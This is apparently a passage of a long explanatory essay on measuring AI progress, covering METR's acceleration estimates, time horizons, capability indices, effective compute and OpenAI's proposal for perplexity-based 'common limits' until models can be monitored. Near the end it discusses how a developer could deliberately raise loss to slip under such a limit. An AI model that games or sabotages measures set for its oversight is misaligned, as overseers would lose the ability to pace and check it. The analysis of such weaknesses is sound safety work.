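The overall judgement concerns well-specified tasks and compares the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

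The result also depends on where the change is assumed to begin. After announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the growth rate had risen by a factor of 1.86 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview, was almost back on the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with no lasting change in the growth rate, but argues that the unreleased models METR saw rule this out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

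EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. METR thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025, though it ruled out faster growth in training compute. It also warned that over-training on benchmarks, or unusually slow growth in the earlier period, could have made the estimated acceleration too high.

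Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The published 1.9 is therefore only part of the basis for METR's judgement, and it comes from benchmarks that are mostly private and increasingly saturated.

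Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which reports METR's results for public models, partly using METR's own index, the MCI. According to the paper's full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

### What "twice as fast" means

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the acceleration of AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic wrote publicly that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated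 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this review, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

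The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the scale. If an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 129 in the next, it gains 10 points and then 19, so it rises 1.9 times as fast in the second year. If ability doubles every 10 points, then ability that starts at 1 reaches 2 after the first year and about 7.5 after the second. Those gains are 1 and about 5.5, so ability grows about 5.5 times as fast in the second year. If instead each point above 110 is worth only about half as much ability as each point below it, ability grows at about the same rate in both years.

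Part of the 5.5 would appear even if the index had risen by the same amount each year. With two equal gains of 10 points, ability would go from 1 to 2 to 4, so the second gain would be twice the first. Counting doublings of ability per year gives 1.9 again, since there was one doubling in the first year and 1.9 in the second. "Twice as fast" is therefore incomplete without a unit. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not give a unit.

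Some arguments that mention index points do not depend on the points being equal in size. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which a higher ECI provides more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which raises the ECI further. If we stretch the upper part of the scale, the same research effort yields more points there, but each point provides less labour. These changes cancel out, so the forecast for research labour stays the same. Stretching the scale would, however, change a forecast that the index itself will accelerate.

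### One number for many abilities

All these calculations assume that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say that it can't, and that they assume it for simplicity. Some of their prediction errors follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The two companies may have trained their models for different things.

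A specialised model can get a misleadingly low score. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from November 2023, scores 95.6 on the public index. LLaMA-7B, a general model released nine months earlier with about a fifth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scores 96.0. These similar scores are a poor guide for choosing a programming model. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected for a model that scores 160 overall.

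A single number still describes AI models fairly well, because companies build them in similar ways from similar data. A benchmark that is hard for one model is therefore usually hard for the others, but it may not be hard for people. Suppose most models do well on a test of obscure facts and badly on a test of following a ball down ramps. The facts test will rank as easy on the index and the ball test as hard. A person who scores 10% on the facts test and 100% on the ball test then has no sensible place on the scale, because the first score puts them below most models and the second puts them above all of them.

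### IQ scores for AI

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, and the two are alike in several ways. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and AI models show the same pattern across benchmarks, so one number can summarise much of their performance. The zero and the unit are conventions in both cases. Classical IQ tests rank people against a sample of the population, then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the test-makers chose that curve, much as the logistic curve fixes the steps of the ECI.

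GPT-5 scores 150 on the index because Epoch AI chose that number, so the score can't be read as an IQ. An IQ of 150 means that fewer than one person in a thousand scores as high, but the index contains no information about how people would do.

Giving a chatbot an actual IQ test doesn't solve this, even though the test has human norms. The score shows what share of people would have scored lower. For a person, it also helps to predict success at school and work, because human abilities tend to go together. That pattern is much weaker across people and machines. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and someone who could repeat fifty would have an extraordinary memory. A language model can repeat fifty because the digits are in the text it is processing, and we can't infer from this whether it can plan a project or remember last week's conversation. The test's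 questions and answers may also have been in the model's training data.

On the bell curve, an IQ of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, and 76 billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive. A claim that an AI has an IQ of 200, or will soon have one of 1,000, therefore does not describe any measured level of ability.

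## Time horizons: ability measured in hours of human work

A point on a capabilities index means nothing outside the index. METR avoids this problem by measuring AI models in hours of human work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and works out how long a task can take people before a model fails at it half the time. That time is the model's 50% time horizon.

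The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is by how long a person would need to do it. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that runs unattended all night may be doing a task that would take a person an hour or a month.

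A thousand one-hour maths problems also count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 are mostly software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours, and 7 are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours. A typical one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules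 from examples.

METR hired software engineers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, and recorded more than 800 attempts at its tasks, lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task is two hours long. For 21 tasks METR had no usable attempts, so its researchers estimated the time.

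Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. With natural logarithms, it becomes simpler when written as odds:

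odds of success = (h / t)^β

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so these two horizons give a β of about 0.8. The formula then predicts that GPT-5 completes about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

These percentages are averages over very different tasks. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As on FrontierMath, its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. A 50% horizon therefore reflects which tasks a model can do more than its chance of success on any one of them.

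### From two seconds to a working week

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval: 5 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its task set twice over this period, so the figures are only roughly comparable. In the 2025 paper, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The pace then seemed to pick up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

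The models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure well. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Time Horizon 1.1, released in early 2026, expanded the set to 228 tasks, but few of the new ones were very long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) does not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because the longest tasks are scarce and their lengths are often people's guesses. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

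In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR (2026) judged the next version, Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mostly on what Anthropic had told it and on one test, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

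In November Kinniment and colleagues updated the time-horizon chart with tasks that would take people far longer, and some that were more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months.

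The doubling time is much better established than any model's horizon. If METR's one-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, but the doubling time won't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

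### Is twice the horizon twice the ability?

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. Time has a true zero, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour task. But Lewis, whose general case against AI scales opened the subject, argues that a model that can do the longer task is not twice as good.

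Lewis starts from the percentage of METR's tasks that each model completes. Each increase of 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in the percentage is an exponential rise in hours. This is roughly what one would expect from the task set, which ranges from one second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling would bring another 6% of them within a model's reach.

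METR did measure the human times separately, so it is a real discovery that better models can do exponentially longer tasks. Lewis accepts this but suggests that it is a discovery about people. The time a person needs seems to rise exponentially with difficulty:

time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Each equal step up in difficulty or down in ability then multiplies the time by the same factor. Psychologists find roughly this pattern in how long people take on tasks ranging from simple reactions to untimed tests. Lewis would need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer quickly, but we would hesitate to call the student hundreds of times better at maths. If Lewis is right, exponential growth in the horizon corresponds to steady growth in ability.

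If the hours are taken literally, a single version update would also be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI, from the first computers to reasoning models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the update was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

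The 719-minute estimate is very uncertain, and at the bottom of its interval Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of only 318 minutes. The literal reading would still be wrong, because the horizon has doubled many times and each doubling adds as many minutes as the entire total before it.

Nobody finds it absurd when some other quantities grow like this. If a company's revenue rises from $293 million to $719 million, the latest increase is larger than all its earlier growth. So Lewis's example shows that horizons are unlike ability only if we already think that ability is unlike revenue. The example relies on a judgement about how much better Opus 4.6 is, which most people who used both models would probably share.

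Employers pay for labour by the hour, which is the best reason to think time may be the right measure after all. In *Is there a half-life*, discussed below, Ord also credits METR's use of human time with making very different tasks comparable.

But a horizon is the length of a job, and an employer who wants to know how much work a model can take over also needs to know how many jobs there are of each length. Suppose a firm has jobs that take one, two, four, eight and sixteen hours, with 16 hours of work in total at each length, and an AI can do every job up to its horizon. When the horizon goes from four hours to eight, the AI takes over 16 more hours of work, and when it goes from eight to sixteen, it takes over another 16. Each doubling saves this firm the same number of hours, so the logarithm of the horizon is the better guide even for someone who counts only hours saved. If the firm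 had a single job of each length, the same two doublings would save 8 hours and then 16, and the horizon itself would be the better guide.

Even on a logarithmic scale, equal steps may not be equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the AI results and compared it with the human times. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates, which allow for this flat stretch, predict results on unseen tasks better than METR's straight line does.

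### Why longer tasks are harder

A horizon would mean more if we knew why models fail at longer tasks. Ord proposed a simple answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A long task is a chain of short steps, all equally difficult, and the model has to get through every one. This is the pᵏ formula for chained steps, with minutes of human time in place of the number of steps. The chance of success then halves with every additional horizon's worth of work:

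P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Jacob Hilton offered an alternative in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task has more steps, but it is also more likely to contain one that is exceptionally hard, and perhaps only the hardest step matters. Hilton imagines that the task draws random numbers in proportion to its length, while the model draws them in proportion to its ability. The model succeeds if it draws the highest number of all. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so

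P(success) = h / (h + t)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula behind Elo ratings, with the task as the opponent. It is also METR's formula with β equal to 1. The table's last column uses METR's formula with the β that fits GPT-5's two published horizons.

| Length of task | Ord | Hilton | GPT-5, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth of the horizon | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| a quarter of the horizon | 84% | 80% | 76% |
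| equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 9% | 13% |

The two accounts hardly differ on short tasks but differ greatly on long ones. Hilton's is closer to METR's curve for GPT-5, though METR assumed a curve with the same general shape as Hilton's. Comparing β across models is a better check, since Hilton's account predicts that it should be about 1 for all of them. For the 14 AI models Hilton examined, β ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and was below 1 for all but two. Hilton points out that errors in the human times would flatten the curves and lower β in this way.

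Differences between tasks could have the same effect. GPT-5 always succeeded on some two-hour tasks and always failed on others, which neither account would predict. If tasks of the same length differ this much, a model will fail some short tasks and complete some very long ones, so its success rate will fall more slowly with length than either formula implies.

Hilton concedes that both accounts are too simple. Ord's leaves out the model's ability to recover from small errors, and Hilton's leaves out the chance of failing at a step that isn't the hardest. Ord replied that a constant failure rate was only a first approximation and that a better account would probably replace it, perhaps one in which the model must pass a series of steps of varying difficulty.

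Either account would give "twice the horizon" an exact meaning. For Ord, it means half as many fatal errors per hour of human work. For Hilton, it means twice the odds of success on every task, equivalent to a lead of 120 Elo points. Both definitions are much clearer than "twice as good", but they describe performance on METR's kind of task, and neither means being twice as good at software engineering.

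### Whose hours, and how reliably

The chart has become famous well beyond AI research. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin complains that people share it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading, and explains on its results page that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do a day of a professional's normal work, let alone automate all jobs.

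The people METR timed were new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors make some repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon would equal between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who knew the project well. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

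On an exponential trend, even a large constant error shifts the dates surprisingly little. A factor of 18 is just over four doublings, or about 15 months at the latest rate. An error that varies with task length would matter more. For example, METR may have had more skilled people on its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler warns that this could change the doubling time itself, and has asked METR for the data to check.

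METR also ignores failed attempts when it calculates the length of a task, although people failed almost half the time on tasks longer than a minute. If someone gives up after ten hours, the task probably takes longer than the successful times imply. Accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, so this error makes AI look worse than it is, the opposite of the effect of the contractors' lack of context.

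Many readers also object to a 50% standard, since few employers would keep someone who failed half their tasks. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate (every 204 days, against 207). METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. The formula would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute.

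The 50% and 80% horizons can grow at different rates. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 2.5 times but the 80% horizon only about 1.4 times. METR's method may be part of the reason. METR fits one curve to tasks of every length, so unexpected failures on short tasks flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Lewis reports that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at all the short tasks it failed, its 50% horizon would have been about a quarter shorter. Using the same slope for every model would largely prevent this effect, and Nguyen and Fithian confirm an earlier finding by METR that a shared slope also predicts better.

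### Tasks that need judgment

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that METR's tasks are too tidy. They come with clear instructions, involve no other people, and produce results that a program can mark. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. But even the messier tasks had automatic marking, and METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole.

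Horizons also vary between fields. METR found that horizons outside software follow similar exponential trends but have very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the 80% horizons implied by METR's trend are 33 times as long as those measured on real work inside OpenAI.

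In its November update, METR tried to test judgment directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. The article says that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, so "none" may be too strong.

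METR had seen similar weaknesses in June, when Claude Mythos 5, working on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. A person who made those choices might waste a month of work, even if all their code worked.

A year earlier, the best models were "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, so they have improved. But "clearly below" and "borderline above" are points on an ordinal scale, so they can't show whether judgment is improving as fast as programming or a tenth as fast. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

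## Compute and prediction error as measures of ability

All the measures so far depend on which tasks people choose and how they mark the answers. Developers also have two numbers for each model that largely avoid this: the amount of computation used to train it and how well it predicts ordinary text. Both have a true zero, so ratios between models are meaningful, but neither measures ability directly.

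### Effective compute

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. It is a poor guide to ability because methods keep improving. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these included models that had advanced the frontier. People often overestimate training compute, perhaps because they judge it from what the models can do.

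Effective compute adjusts for better methods. It is the number of operations that older methods would have needed for the same result:

effective compute = actual compute × gain in efficiency

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of prediction error has halved about every eight months. At that rate, it halves three times in two years, an 8-fold gain in efficiency. If a company also uses 16 times as many operations as it did two years earlier, its effective compute has grown 128-fold. But the halving time could be anywhere from about 2 to 22 months, so the two-year efficiency gain could be between about 2-fold and 4,000-fold.

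In 2023, Davidson and colleagues introduced a related measure, the compute-equivalent gain, to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain of more than five, and some had a gain of more than twenty.

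Suppose that a model scores 40% on a maths test, and that a new way of checking its answers raises this to 50%. Past results show that ten times the training compute adds 20 points in this range. The technique adds half as many points, so it is worth half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(10/20) ≈ 3.2

The same technique may have a very different value on other tests. The figures in this table are invented.

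| Test | Points added by the technique | Points added by ten times the compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 10 | 20 | 3.2 |
| History quiz | 1 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Long office tasks | 6 | 2 | 1,000 |

The technique helps most with maths, but its largest compute-equivalent gain is on office tasks, because extra compute hardly improves performance on them. No single figure describes the technique as a whole. The ordinary average of the three gains is 335, while the geometric average is 16.

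One advantage of the compute-equivalent gain over the scales we have looked at is that it does not require equal intervals of ability. To find the gain on the maths test, we only need to know how much compute would have brought the model to 50% without the technique. Converting every score to log-odds, or to any other scale that keeps the scores in the same order, would not change that amount, provided there are enough results to look it up instead of interpolating.

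"Ten times the compute" is a ratio of inputs, like ten times the hours of tutoring, so it doesn't measure how much ability has grown. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of roughly −0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the error by only about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute.

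Compute spent on using a model follows a similar pattern. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* covers cases where a model makes many attempts at each problem. Between scores of about 20% and 80%, each further percentage point multiplies the compute needed by about the same factor. A tenfold increase in compute may therefore add a lot of ability or very little, so the gain has to be measured from the results.

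### Loss and perplexity

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Later stages teach them to answer questions, write code and use tools, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

To measure prediction error, developers use text that the model has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "chocolate". One takes the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, repeats this for every token in the text, and averages the results:

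loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so it is also called log-perplexity. Perfect prediction gives a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as for predicting a fair coin toss.

Loss also has a natural unit, the bit. A compression program uses short codes for likely text and long codes for unlikely text, so a better predictor produces smaller files. Dividing the loss by 0.69 gives the average number of bits per token in the compressed file. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), builds on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training better and better compressors.

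A low loss requires well-judged probabilities as well as good guesses. Suppose one model chooses correctly between two options 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 80%, for a loss of 0.50. Another model is right 90% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99.9%. Its loss is higher, at 0.69, because the logarithm makes the loss from each confident mistake large. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows this with models that copy strings of bits, and warns that choosing the model with the lowest perplexity can mean choosing a less accurate one.

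### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using such figures in safety agreements. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Before crossing a limit, for example, they might need a replacement for the current method of monitoring models, which is to read their written reasoning. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders made a broader proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability.

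The figures are measured on OpenAI's own code, which it kept out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

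A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.91 is 8%, which sounds small for the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But no model could reduce the loss to zero, because even the best reader of half a program can't be sure what its author wrote next. Nobody knows how much of the loss is unavoidable. If the unavoidable part were 0.6, a figure invented for illustration, the avoidable part would have fallen from 0.39 to 0.31, or by 21%. If the unavoidable part were 0.5, the fall would be 16%.

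| Way of stating the improvement | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the 0.76 model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss | 8% | 16% |
| Fall in perplexity | 8% | 14% |
| Fall in loss above an invented floor of 0.6 | 21% | 48% |
| Rise in the probability of a typical 100-token passage | 3,000-fold | 3-million-fold |

The last row uses the pᵏ formula again. A small improvement on each token compounds over a long passage, so the same two improvements can look modest per token and enormous over the whole passage.

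None of these numbers shows what a model can do at a given loss. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 either, and says that developers may not be testing for it today. This uncertainty is an argument against the scale, but also an argument for setting a limit as a precaution against abilities that nobody has foreseen.

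*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has also held up remarkably well as a measure of progress, while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Predicting a fixed text has no top score for a model to reach, although unavoidable error eventually stops loss from falling further.

### The shape of OpenAI's curve

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range takes about five or six months at the newer rate, compared with about three years at the older one.

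The date of the change is odd, because growth in both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons seems to have sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. In the first two and a half of those years, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's best models went from 4 minutes to more than two hours. Someone who tracked only loss would have thought progress had almost stopped. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning.

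Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its set of unseen code is small. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) links to a post by Ord for another criticism, that OpenAI measures loss on code while recent models have trained with more focus on code. If so, part of the fall since February could reflect this change in training rather than a general improvement in prediction.

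Ivanov measured the perplexity of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on code, web pages and a mixture of other text. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and Ivanov infers that the focus on code doesn't matter much. The results are somewhat reassuring, but they come from other companies' models and don't show whether OpenAI's curve would bend as sharply on ordinary prose. OpenAI could largely answer this by publishing the same curve for several kinds of text.

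A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens could also distort the curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Fewer, longer tokens are each harder to predict, so such a change could have hidden progress around 2024, but it could not explain a fall that began in 2026.

Tokens cause more trouble when companies compare their models' losses. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total error of 900 in natural-log units. If the first divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. The first would appear to be at GPT-4's level, and the second slightly past the model that made mathematical discoveries, which had a loss of 0.76. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models and found that differences in tokens alone could shift perplexity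 by up to 21.6%, or about 0.2 in loss. That is almost as much as the fall from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim (2026) says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic seem much closer to it. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens isn't hard. The adjustment does seem easy, since one can divide the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens. Everyone would also have to use the same text, which is harder to arrange because a shared text may end up in somebody's training data.

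### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's private capabilities index.

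| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. That difference is more than twice the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

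Loss and the index rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders, however far apart the index points are, so loss is not reliable even for ranking finished models by ability. It is a better measure of the foundation on which later training builds. Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher AECI than the company's best public model.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could easily raise the loss on purpose. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives some real text a probability of zero, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. A milder version would be hard to notice in the average loss. If semicolons were one token in a hundred and a developer made the model give them a probability of one in a million, the loss would rise by about 0.14, which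 would bring the 0.76 model almost back to GPT-4's level.

In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman agrees that it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities people care about. Manheim thinks that loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures, except by deliberate sabotage. A company would have a reason to sabotage the measure if it had to stop training at a loss of 0.70, but not if it only used loss to steer its own research. Kaplan wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, which would make sabotage harder. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays contain no such check.

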